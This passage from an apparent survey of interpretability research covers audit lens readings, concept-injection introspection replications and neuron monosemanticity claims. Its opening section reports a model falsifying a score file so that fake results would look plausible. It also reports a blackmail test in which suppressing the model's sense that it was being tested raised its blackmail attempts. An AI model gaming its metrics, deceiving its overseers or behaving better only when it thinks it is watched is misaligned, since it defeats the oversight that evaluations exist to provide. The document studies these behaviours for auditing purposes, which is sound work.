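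### Lens readings in safety audits

Developers also use interpretability methods to audit models before release, and they report some of the results in system cards. Gurnee and colleagues describe several cases from such audits. In one, from the 2026 audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead. The J-lens showed "realistic" in the sentence where the model decided on the edit, and "manipulation" while it typed the false values. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model intended to make the false data look plausible.

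A reader can check the instructions and the model's actions in the linked transcript. Editing the file is a serious failure whatever the lens shows. But the reader can't verify the lens readouts or tell how unusual they are. A transcript of 1,000 tokens, with ten words at each of 25 layers, gives 250,000 places where a suspicious word could appear. To interpret "manipulation", a reader would need to know how often the word appears when the model edits a file honestly.

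Another experiment in the same article includes that kind of comparison. The researchers counted how often words from a fixed list, including "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", appeared across 40 ordinary coding prompts. The words appeared often in models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and almost never in an otherwise similar model without that training. This is much better evidence that the lens can detect a hidden tendency, though Nanda suspects that this one is easy to detect.

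The best-known audit result comes from an invented blackmail scenario, in which Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who is having an affair plans to shut it down. The lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". After Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-lens vectors of 28 tokens linked to tests and fiction, the share of responses in which the model called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%. Attempts at blackmail rose from 0 of 180 to 13 of 180 (7%).

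The developer's researchers conclude that recognising the test was one cause of the good behaviour, but stress that the model still refused in most runs. Nanda suggests a more mundane explanation for some of the effect: removing these vectors may simply stop the model from writing words such as "test", which may change how the rest of the response develops. He still expects some real effect, because the intact model never attempted blackmail, even in runs where it didn't mention a test. Removing 28 unrelated tokens, matched for how active they are, would show how much of the increase in blackmail comes from the ablation itself.

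### A negative result from Google DeepMind

By contrast, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large public collection of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, in 2024. In March 2025, its interpretability team published the post *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. The team had tested whether autoencoder features helped detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data.

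Ordinary linear probes did better than sparse autoencoders. Autoencoders trained specifically on chat data closed about half the gap. The team lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders but kept them as one of its tools.

The result went against the team's earlier investment, so wishful thinking is a less likely explanation for it. It could still be wrong, because poor training or an unsuitable task can produce a negative result, and a team that wants to change direction may welcome one. The result is also weak evidence about other uses of autoencoders, such as suggesting hypotheses. Nanda, who leads the team, still describes autoencoders in his commentary as useful but flawed, and he considers the J-lens a comparable tool. Since the Gemma models and many of the autoencoders are public, outsiders can test the post's conclusion without trusting the team's motives.

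## Reading replications, with concept injection as the main case

"It replicated" can mean that a team reran the original code, repeated the experiment with new prompts, ran it on another model, or used the method to ask a new question. A success or failure implies something different in each case.

| | What changes | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Nothing: same model, data and analysis | The procedure gives the reported numbers, including any mistake in it | There is an error, an unreported setting or a chance result |
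| Replication on the same model | The prompts, concepts or code | The result doesn't depend on the original materials | The claim is wrong or narrower than stated |
| Replication on another model | The model, and usually the code | The claim holds more widely | The claim may still be true of the original model |
| Extension | The question, for example how the effect arises | There is something new to learn from the effect | The new idea may be wrong even if the effect is real |

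Reproduction is the easiest of these to automate. MechEvalAgent (February 2026), for example, reruns interpretability studies automatically. But if a probing study lacks a control task, rerunning it will give the same high accuracy, which will be just as hard to interpret.

With a closed model, outsiders can only try another model or an extension. A failure on one other model may only narrow the claim. But after failures on many similar models, the developer should be able to explain how its own model differs.

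Replications often cover only part of a report. In 2026, Anthropic published work on directions for emotions in Claude. Outside studies of open-weight models recovered the valence geometry, the arrangement of emotions from unpleasant to pleasant, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.83 in two small models. They largely did not test whether steering with these directions changes behaviour, so the evidence for that claim still comes mainly from Anthropic's own experiments.

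Concept injection has had many more outside tests, and they disagree.

### Lindsey's experiment on Claude

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Claude models notice when a researcher adds a concept to their activations. Anthropic first published the paper in its web journal in October 2025.

To get a direction for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations just before the model answered *Tell me about bread* and subtracted the average for other words. In the test, the model read a message from a researcher who could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half the trials. After the model's reply, "Ok", the researcher asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. Lindsey added the direction from just before this question until the end of the answer.

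Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. A successful answer had to be coherent, claim to detect a thought, name the right concept, and make the claim before mentioning the concept. The last condition is needed because a model steered towards a word tends to write it, and can then notice the odd word in its own text. This happened in one trial, where the model denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, and then changed its answer.

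Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. Injections that were too weak went unnoticed, and those that were too strong produced garbled text. The released models never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection, which is compatible with an underlying false positive rate of up to 3%.

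The result also depends on telling the model about injections. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%. But just 2 of 50 answers suggested any awareness of the injected concept.

Lindsey counts a model's correct report as introspection only if it also meets three conditions. The report must depend causally on the internal state, the model must not infer it from its own output, and the model must represent the fact that it is in that state, rather than just being inclined to say a word. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiment gives only indirect evidence for the last condition and calls the ability "highly unreliable". His claim therefore has four parts: that models detect injections, that they can name the concept, that they do so through access to their own states, and that this is true of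 current language models more generally. Some of these could be true and others false.

### Does injection just make "yes" more likely?

The main rival explanation is that injection disturbs the model and makes it less confident in any answer. Without an injection, Claude answers "no" to the detection question. If the disturbance makes "no" less likely, some answers will become "yes" even though nothing in the model has detected the injection.

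Lindsey tested this on Opus 4.1 with unrelated control questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and found no increase in "yes" answers. But counting answers can hide a shift. Let d be the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". If the model must choose one of the two, then

$$p(\text{yes})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

Suppose injection adds 4 to d whatever the question. A detection question that starts at d = −3 moves to 1, and the probability of "yes" rises from 5% to 73%. A control question that starts at −10 moves to −6, and its probability rises from 0.005% to 0.25%. In 100 sampled answers to the control question, there would most likely be no "yes" at all. Someone counting answers would conclude that injection affects only the detection question, although it moved both by the same amount. It is better to compare the shifts:

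$$S=\Delta d_{\text{detection}}-\Delta d_{\text{control}}$$

Godet (2025), in *Introspection or confusion?*, made this comparison on the open-weight model Mistral 22B, using the control question of whether 1 + 1 = 3. As the injection grew stronger, d rose in much the same way for both questions, and it followed the same pattern across layers. At a medium strength, the model answered "yes" to the detection question and "no" to the control question, which could easily be mistaken for introspection. Godet found the same effect in smaller Qwen and Llama models, and attributes it to d moving towards zero when noise makes the model less certain.

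Godet adds that these experiments have no bearing on larger models. A commenter who repeated the test on Gemma 2 models got mixed results. The detection and control answers moved together for some concepts, but for others, such as "logic" in the 27-billion-parameter model, the detection answer changed to "yes" while the control stayed below its starting point.

### Two ways to measure the effect in Qwen

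Logits can also show an effect that sampled answers miss. Vogel (2025), in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, injected "cat" into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model. When asked, the model denied that there was an injected thought. Vogel then compared the probability of "yes" with and without the injection, and tried longer prompts. One prompt explained how a transformer could access its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. Another replaced this information with filler text of the same length.

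| Question and prompt | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with "cat" injected | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, short prompt | 0.150% | 0.522% | +1.3 |
| Detection, informative prompt | 0.757% | 53.125% | +5.0 |
| Detection, filler text | 0.020% | 4.199% | +5.4 |
| Factual questions, informative prompt | 0.001% | 0.005% | about +1.6 |

The last column is calculated from Vogel's percentages. Log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), which equals d when "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers. The figure for factual questions is rough because it comes from heavily rounded averages.

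With the informative prompt, d moved about three times as far on the detection question as on the factual ones. Noise that pushes d towards zero should have moved it further on the factual questions, since they started much further from zero. This is fairly good evidence that something beyond a general shift towards "yes" contributed to the difference.

The apparent effect of the informative text also depends on the choice of measure. Vogel compared 53% with 4% and concluded that the text helped beyond the effect of its length. In log-odds, however, injection had at least as large an effect with the filler. The informative text mainly made the model more likely to say "yes" even without injection, and injection then raised the probability past 50%. This comparison covers only one concept.

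Vogel also improved on Lindsey's design by injecting the concept only while the model read the first message and a prepared reply, then turning the injection off before the detection question. A transformer stores some of its results for earlier tokens and uses them when it processes later ones, so any effect on the answer had to come through those stored results.

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) extended this to nine concepts, with ten versions of each direction. After an injection, the average probability of "yes" was 0.3% with no extra text and 39.9% with the informative text. The text practically tells the model that introspection works, but without an injection it raised the average only from 0.2% to 0.8%.

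In Lindsey's test, the model also had to name the concept, so comparing this 39.9% with Lindsey's 20% does not show that Qwen is twice as good as Claude.

The controls are less conclusive than they first appear. Responses to questions with an obvious answer shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points, but they start so close to 0 or 100% that even a sizeable shift in d would barely change them. Questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, are a harder test, and responses to these shifted by up to 25.8 points. The largest shift on the detection question was 39.1 points, but in several conditions responses to the confusing questions shifted more than responses to the detection question. Random noise of the same size as the concept directions had almost no effect, so the direction of the push matters as well as its size.

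In the naming test, the model had to choose the concept's number from a shuffled list. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues read the answer from a layer near the end of the network. In the best of 24 prompt combinations, the probability on the right number was 99.9% for "programming", 89% for "death" and 86% for "truth", but the model never identified "cats" or "bread". They summarise these results as 1.66 bits of mutual information, which measures how much the answers reveal about the injected concept. Perfect answers would give log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. With the informative text and an accurate description of the injection, the figure was 1.05 bits.

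Detection is fragile, with accuracy across the same 24 combinations ranging from 50.1%, about what guessing would achieve, to 84%, averaged over trials with and without an injection. The best prompt gave the model a page of filler text, then asked vaguely whether some concept seemed salient. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge that the model could answer this question from the concept's direct effect, without noticing that anyone had intervened.

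They also tried two larger models. With the informative text, Qwen2.5-72B reached 88.6%, but Llama 3.3 70B fell from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing. A prompt that brings out the ability in one model can therefore hide it in another, so failure with a single prompt is weak evidence that a model lacks it.

Using the logit lens, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that "yes" became much more likely around layer 60 of 64 and that its probability then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. They suggest that the model detects the injection but suppresses the report, perhaps because of post-training. They did not intervene on the last layers to test this.

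### Which sentence did the researchers change?

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem with "yes" by asking questions with a different kind of answer. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model.

They began with a yes-or-no test. After they adjusted for the model's usual preference for "no", its accuracy reached 97.3% with a strong injection at the first layer. But the same injection raised d by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on factual control questions. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 and differed by about 0.01 on average. In this model, the apparent detection was entirely a shift towards "yes". Such close agreement between different questions is a little surprising, and the code is public, so this would be a good result to reproduce.

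Hahami and colleagues then injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked the model which injection was stronger. They swapped the strengths and asked again, to cancel any bias toward the first or second sentence. Accuracy reached 83% when they injected at layer 3, against 50% for guessing. In another test, the model had to identify which of ten sentences contained an injection. It was right up to 88% of the time, against 10% for guessing. In both tests, accuracy was close to chance when they injected at later layers.

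A general push towards "yes" can't explain these results, because the model answers with a number. They show that its answers depend on where the disturbance is and how large it is. It is less clear whether this is introspection, because an injection at layer 2 or 3 comes so early that it may act much like a change to the words themselves, and the model could be picking the sentence that reads oddly. Researchers could test this by asking which sentence seems strangest, without mentioning injections. If the model chose the injected sentence just as often, it could be answering without recognising anything about its own states.

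### Detecting something without knowing what

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's test on two of the largest open-weight models, using 821 concepts. They sampled answers, as Lindsey had, and calculated the rates among coherent ones.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to detect a thought, by injection layer | 3.6 to 53.9% | 4.3 to 31.7% |
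| Also names the right concept | 1.3 to 13.9% | 0.7 to 12.9% |
| False positives | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

Both models detected injections far more often than they named the injected concept, even though the grader was told to be very lenient and could accept "cold" for "snow". Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models had partial access to the concept, we would expect near misses, such as "river" for "ocean". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is, using whatever word comes easily.

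Their other experiments support the same conclusion. When they stopped steering Qwen before it answered, it detected injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in the middle or later layers. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into an answer, while correct ones took about 43 words on average for injections at layer 35. One would expect this if continued steering gradually pushed the model towards the right word.

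This seems to conflict with the shuffled-list results in *Latent Introspection*, where the model still picked out several concepts with steering off. Lederman and Mahowald reply that information about the concept may persist in the stored results without the model recognising it as an injected thought. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. Detection was no better than guessing on their prompts with the most information about the concept.

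Lederman and Mahowald also designed better controls than most. Steering rarely changed the answers to factual questions to "yes", but it often did so for absurd questions in the same format as the detection question. At one setting, the steered Qwen model said in 29% of its coherent answers that it had hands it could feel, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Detection was more common than either at the layers they trusted most, so subtracting these rates leaves a detection rate above zero but well below the raw figure.

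In another control, the steered model read about a different model and judged whether someone had injected a thought into that model. At many layers, it said "yes" as often as when asked about itself. An early version of the paper treated the layers where the two rates differed as evidence of direct access to internal states. But the question about the other model was longer, and when Lederman and Mahowald made the question about the model itself equally long, its detection rate in early layers dropped too. A shorter question about another model brought back some of the gap, but they now have less confidence in the early version's argument for direct access and explain why in an appendix.

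### Tracing detection inside Gemma

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, tried to find out how detection works. Lindsey is a co-author, so the paper is not an independent check on his ideas, but others can repeat most of the work because it uses open-weight models. The International Conference on Machine Learning has since published the paper in its 2026 proceedings.

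In Gemma 3 27B, the best setting gave a detection rate of about 39% over 500 concepts, with no false positives. Macar and colleagues looked for the features responsible using transcoders, which are relatives of sparse autoencoders. They found "gate" features that promote the answer "no", and many more earlier features that respond to injections and suppress the gates. Resetting the gates to their no-injection values reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from injected runs into runs without an injection made the model report a thought in up to 25.1% of trials. The gates are therefore necessary for much of the effect and sufficient for some of it.

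Naming depended mostly on later layers. This result comes from interventions inside a third model, so it adds a different kind of evidence for Lederman and Mahowald's separation of detection from naming.

The circuit doesn't rule out the rival explanation, however. A feature that promotes "no" could do so for many questions, and suppressing it would then make "yes" more likely on all of them. One could test this directly by inserting the gates' values from injected runs into runs with control questions that start at the same d.

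The results on training are ambiguous in the same way. The base version of Gemma claimed to detect a thought in about 40% of trials with or without an injection. In OLMo, another model family, the ability appeared only after direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Macar and colleagues conclude that this training creates the ability. But the training also gives the model a firm default of answering "no", and noise can weaken that default only once it exists. A base model already close to undecided should hardly change when a concept is injected, which is what they found.

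Other results are harder to explain as a single push towards "yes". For example, in 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, the model detected both the direction from one concept to the other and the opposite direction. If detection depended on how far an injection moved the model along one "yes" direction, only one of the two should have been detected. Noise that weakens every confident answer could still lead the model to report an injection in both cases, so this result excludes only the simplest version of the rival account.

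Macar and colleagues also removed a direction linked to refusals, which raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% at a lower injection strength. False positives rose from 0 to 7.3%. They take this as evidence that ordinary testing underestimates the ability. They also cite a study by Rivera and Africa, who trained models to detect steering with up to 95.5% accuracy. That study is an extension rather than a replication, since training can give a model an ability it didn't have before.

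### A null result on a model where others found the effect

Using Lindsey's strict definition of success, the forum post on Llama 3.1 405B reports no successes in 400 trials with an injection and no false positives in 80 trials without one. With weaker injections the text was coherent but the concept didn't appear, while with stronger ones the model named the concept but wrote nonsense. The post tentatively suggests that the ability comes from Anthropic's particular post-training.

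Lederman and Mahowald found detection in the same model, and the most important difference between the two studies is probably the layer where the concept was injected. The post's author followed Lindsey and injected about two-thirds of the way through the network, at layer 84 of 126, and also tried layers 70, 90 and 100. Lederman and Mahowald had their best results at layer 30. At layer 70, they found detection in only 4.3% of coherent answers, and at layer 80 the model named the right concept in 0.7%. The null result therefore comes from a part of the network where the positive study also found very little.

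The post also covers only two concepts, "love" and text in capital letters, with 20 trials for each combination of concept, strength and prompt. Twenty trials are too few to rule out a low success rate, but a combination with a true rate of 20% would have only about a 1% chance of producing no successes, so the result is evidence against a rate like Claude's at the tested settings. The post also lists compressed parameters, which were necessary to fit the model on rented hardware, as a possible cause of failure.

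In the post, copying Lindsey's method produced no strict successes in Llama 3.1 405B, but this doesn't rule out that the model can detect injections. Other developers' models show part of the effect, so the case that Anthropic's post-training causes it is weak.

### The 2026 critiques and the replies

A later forum post argued for the rival explanation using results from 14 open-weight models from five families. It attributed apparent introspection to higher entropy, meaning that injection makes the model's answers less certain, and to the steered concept leaking into the text. The average difference between the shifts on detection and factual questions (S above) was 0.013, close to zero. The post also found that injection tended to move d towards zero, whether d started positive or negative.

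The average hides large differences between models. S was 4.14 for one small Qwen model and 3.27 for a small Llama model, but −2.79 and −2.83 for two others. The published 95% interval, from −0.14 to 0.16, is far too narrow to describe this variation. If injection shifts d more on questions with a firmer initial "no", S also depends on which factual questions the researcher picks. A very obvious control question could then give a negative S even in a model that detects injections. Using control questions that start at the same d as the detection question would avoid this.

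A second test in the post is more informative. The researcher asks the model whether it detects a thought about a particular concept, then injects either that concept or a very different one. None of the 14 models was significantly more likely to answer "yes" when the concept matched. This is good evidence that their yes-or-no answers don't depend on which concept was injected, and fits Lederman and Mahowald's findings.

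In the comments, Vogel objected that steering in these experiments stays on while the model answers, so the concept can affect the text directly. In the Qwen experiments, steering was off by the time the model answered, and a general push towards "yes" can't explain how the model picked a concept from a shuffled list. This is a strong reply about naming in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, but it doesn't remove the evidence for a general shift in the other models. The sample also contained no Claude model.

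Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel raise a different objection in *Can LLMs introspect? A reality check* (2026), which Pearson-Vogel and colleagues summarise. They argue that introspection requires both access that outsiders lack and a computation about the model's own state. In their tests, models that seemed to detect injections couldn't reliably tell them from matched changes to the *input*. If this finding is right, the models may be detecting that something is odd without being able to tell whether the oddity is in the text or in their own activations.

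In a related test, Lindsey injected a thought over the words of a sentence, and Claude could report the thought while also copying out the sentence correctly. This shows that the injection didn't stop the model from reading the sentence, but not that the model could tell an injection from an odd piece of text.

Singh and colleagues also failed to reproduce the effect in Qwen2.5-72B. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that they too found only weak detection in that model without extra text. Its accuracy was 55%, but rose to between 79% and 94% when they added any of their documents, even one about gardening. They also say they never claimed that the model monitors its own states, only that it can report an intervention. They haven't tested whether the model can tell an intervention from a change to the input.

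### Which parts of the claim survive

| Part of Lindsey's claim | Main support | Main problem | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models detect injections | Sampled answers from Claude, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with hardly any false positives | A shift towards "yes" explains the effect in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 22B, and may explain part of it elsewhere | Survives for several large chat models, at uncertain rates |
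| They can name the concept | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B picks several concepts from a list after steering ends | Large models mostly guess wrong, and often say "apple" | Survives in part |
| They do this through access to their own states | Interventions on the gates in Gemma; correct judgements of where an injection is in Llama 3.1 8B | Models may only notice that something is odd, in the text or elsewhere | Open |
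| The ability is general among current models | Detection in several model families | Results depend heavily on the layer, prompt and post-training | Survives only for detection, and not for all models |

None of this refutes Lindsey's figure of 20% for Claude, because nobody outside Anthropic can run the test on those models. But the outside work has shown which controls were missing. Anthropic could rerun Lindsey's test with steering turned off before the question, control questions that start at the same d, and a choice between several named concepts. It could also include trials with odd text but no injection, and publish the logits along with the sampled answers. If Claude still did well, the evidence that it has access to its own states would be much stronger than any from open-weight studies so far.

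## A full assessment of one essay on whether neurons have single meanings

Outsiders can check most of the next case because it concerns networks that anyone can download, whereas they can't rerun Lindsey's test on Claude. On 15 October 2026, the company Goodfire published Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a long essay that he describes as informal and a working hypothesis. Cammarata argues that most neurons have one understandable job, so researchers can study them directly instead of first training a sparse autoencoder to separate their mixed meanings. He had helped establish the opposite view in a 2020 article on circuits in image models and a 2023 project at OpenAI.

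Cammarata revised the published essay on 30 October. On 10 November, he and four colleagues at Goodfire published the technical paper promised in the essay. An outside group posted a first check of that paper on 28 November.

### Superposition and recursive generalization

Since about 2020, the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons has been superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* set out in detail in 2022. A network that needs more concepts than it has neurons can store each concept as a combination of neurons. An invented example fits three concepts into two:

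| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 0 |
| Cars | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Poetry | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer reads a concept by multiplying each activation by the matching number in that concept's row and adding the products. If the input contains only cats, the reading is 1 for cats and −0.5 for the other two concepts, and the network can set the negative readings to zero. If the input contains cats and cars, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and both concepts get a reading of 0.5 instead of 1. This loss hardly matters if cats and cars seldom appear together. Superposition therefore works best for concepts that rarely co-occur, whether or not they are related, so each neuron viewed alone seems to respond to a jumble of concepts.

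Cammarata's alternative is recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one pattern and adds related ones during training. One neuron he describes first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it responded to the last phrase by accident.

The two explanations make different predictions. If concepts share a neuron arbitrarily, retraining the network from a new random start should often produce different combinations. A smaller network should also mix more unrelated concepts, because it has fewer neurons. Cammarata reports testing the second prediction by training modified versions of InceptionV1, a Google image model from 2014, across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller versions, he found neurons for broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather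 than mixtures of unrelated concepts. This is stronger evidence than a list of neurons that each seem to have one meaning, though it is still self-reported.

Even if every neuron had a single meaning, a network could still have superposition elsewhere. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity, in which one neuron has several meanings. GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, has 307,200 neurons but passes only 1,600 numbers per token from layer to layer. If most of its neurons have separate meanings, their outputs must overlap in those 1,600 numbers. Neurons can also be polysemantic when there are enough of them to go around. Two neurons that store two concepts as (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both polysemantic, even though each concept could have had its own neuron.

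### Four claims and a headline

The essay's main claims need separate verdicts, because they concern different networks and need different evidence.

| Claim | Scope | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron thought to mix cats and cars responds to a V shape they share | One neuron in InceptionV1 | Images that separate the shape from cats and cars |
| About 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood | Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model | A fixed rule and raters who don't know what result to expect |
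| About 70% of neurons have one main meaning | A random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL | The same |
| Interpretability may be far more tractable than researchers assumed, possibly soon | Neural networks in general | Explanations of whole behaviours that hold on new inputs |

The press also mixed up the figures. 高 (2026) announced in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* that AI is not a black box and that 99% of neurons are clearly visible. In the essay, 99 to 100% is the share of neurons in the last layer of a retrained image model that are easy to interpret.

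### The cat-and-car neuron

Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1 was a standard example of polysemanticity because it responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now says that both have a pointed outline. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds that V-shaped flames and fox faces activate the neuron, while round shapes reduce its activation. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

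These examples make the V shape a good hypothesis, since foxes and pool tables are neither cats nor cars. But people are good at finding something that two things share. Cammarata reportedly saw the pattern in about five seconds, after thousands of hours with the model, which shows how easily such an idea comes to someone looking for it. To test the hypothesis, researchers could show the network plain V-shaped drawings, cats seen from behind and cars seen from the side. If the V shape fully explains the neuron's responses, the drawings should activate it about as strongly as the faces do, and the other pictures should hardly activate it.

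The revision suggests that the V shape may not explain everything. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata clarified on 30 October that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share a V shape. This is a claim about why cats and cars belong together, and it is weaker than saying that the neuron detects only V shapes.

Cammarata also re-examines the circuit that the 2020 article used to introduce superposition, where a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. Researchers had assumed that later neurons recovered the car feature from this combination. He now says that nothing in the network reads the combination and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit with the right structure. The model's parameters are public, so a critic could refute the first claim by finding a neuron that reads the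 combination.

His broader explanation is that flaws in InceptionV1's architecture overloaded its later layers. He changed the architecture but kept the network's size and training data the same, which is a sensible way to isolate the cause. The comparison still depends on who judged the neurons "easily interpretable" and whether those judges knew which version of the network they were looking at.

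*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) gives some counterevidence. It used sparse autoencoders to split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner features in the network's early layers, where an explanation based on overloaded late layers helps least. This shows that a neuron isn't always the smallest useful unit. It doesn't refute recursive generalization, because an autoencoder could also separate the branches of one concept.

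### Who decides that a neuron has one main job?

The sampling error in the GPT-2 XL figure is easy to calculate. For a share of 70% in a random sample of 500, the 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{500}}\approx 0.04$$

or 4 percentage points either way. This covers only the luck of the draw. It assumes that every neuron received the right rating.

Suppose that s is the share of truly single-job neurons that the raters recognise, and f is the share of other neurons that they wrongly accept. If they accept a share q overall, the true share p is

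$$p=\frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

With q = 0.70 and s = 0.95, the answer depends heavily on f:

| Wrongly accepted neurons (f) | True share with one job (p) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 71% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 40% | 55% |
| 60% | 29% |

The value of f could be high, because annotators in the 2021 experiment mentioned earlier usually found a pattern even in sentences that activated random directions. Researchers can estimate f by mixing the texts that most activate two unrelated neurons and asking raters whether the mixture comes from one neuron with a single meaning.

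The rule for deciding that a neuron has "one main job" matters just as much. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* distinguishes five criteria in current use: a unit responds to a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects a concept, has a short description, plays one causal role, or can't be split further in a way that improves the explanation. The same neuron can meet one criterion and fail another. The paper argues that only the last two define a single meaning, and that the inputs a neuron responds to are inconclusive evidence of one.

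Cammarata discusses many of these choices in a note to the essay. He says the share of neurons with one job depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. His Titanic neuron's strongest activations concern the ship, but its weaker ones extend to other voyages and to steam engines. He also mentions that the threshold can be set as a percentile or as a fraction of the maximum. If a neuron's maximum is 20, its top 1% of activations might reach down to 3, while a cut at half the maximum would exclude everything below 10. He examined some samples more closely, which he calls relatively small, and found that about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered strong activations. Not being an arbitrary mixture is different from having one main job, so the 97% figure can't confirm the 90% figure.

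The Qwen figure also counts *poles*, the positive and negative ends of a neuron's activity. Neurons in many recent language models multiply two quantities, so their activations can be strongly positive or strongly negative:

$$a=\mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot h)\,(u\cdot h)$$

Here h is the input to the neuron, g and u are lists of weights, and SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. A neuron can have one meaning at its positive pole and an unrelated one at its negative pole, and still count as two clean poles. If 90% of poles are clean, and whether one pole is clean is independent of the other, both poles are clean in only 81% of neurons. So the claim that "90% of neurons have a single meaning" is too strong even if Cammarata's estimate is exactly right.

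Some of his examples are more convincing than others. He describes a neuron that responded to "pr", to strings of web-address code and to some Bengali text. When he decoded the strings, they contained "pr" words. The "pr" explanation could easily have failed, since the decoded text might have contained anything. Another neuron supposedly tracks "a sense of righteousness" when a cheap purchase works better than an expensive one. That description might be correct, but someone could have stretched such an elaborate description to fit the examples, so it needs a test on new text.

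### Where the 1.7% came from

Many accounts compare Cammarata's figures with the 1.7% of neurons that he says the OpenAI project found interpretable in 2023. The project's report is *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). In the project, GPT-4 read texts that activated a neuron and wrote a short explanation of the neuron. GPT-4 then used only that explanation to simulate the neuron's activations on text, and a program compared the simulated values with the real ones.

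The 1.7% is 5,203 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. For each of these, the explanation captured more than half of the variance in the neuron's activations. The share of variance captured is the square of the correlation between simulated and real activations, so a neuron needed a correlation above about 0.71 to be counted, and nobody had to judge how many functions it had.

An invented neuron shows how the two rules can disagree. Over 1,000 tokens, its activation is 10 on ten tokens about the Titanic, 2 on 400 various other tokens, and 0 on the rest. The description "mentions of the Titanic" predicts every strong activation, so a rater who looks only at those would say that the neuron has one meaning. But the description explains only 47% of the variance, because it doesn't predict the many weak activations, so the neuron would fail the 2023 test. The rules can also disagree the other way.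 "Cats or cars" might predict a neuron's activations almost perfectly, although it describes two meanings.

The tools changed as well. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* reports that GPT-4 explained neurons less well than humans did, so some neurons may have failed because their explanations were poor. GPT-2 XL's parameters are the same as in 2023, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better explanations, a different rule, or both. It isn't evidence that neurons have become cleaner. The 90% figure also comes from a different network and uses a different unit of counting.

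Even the test in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) may have been too easy in one respect. It checked whether a neuron responds to all texts about the concept in its explanation and to no others. The explanations with the highest confidence still had high error rates, and intervening on the neurons had little or no effect on how the model handled the concept.

A fair comparison would be easy to run. In a summary with the same title as the study, OpenAI said it was releasing all the explanations along with its code for writing and scoring them. Someone could have a 2026 model explain Cammarata's 500 neurons and score the explanations with that code. If the explanations captured more than half of the variance for 20% of the neurons, the rise to 20% would come from better explanations, and the rest of the gap up to 70% would come from the change of rule.

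### What the technical paper adds

The promised paper tests a different network from the essay's audit. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons called experts. They report three main results:

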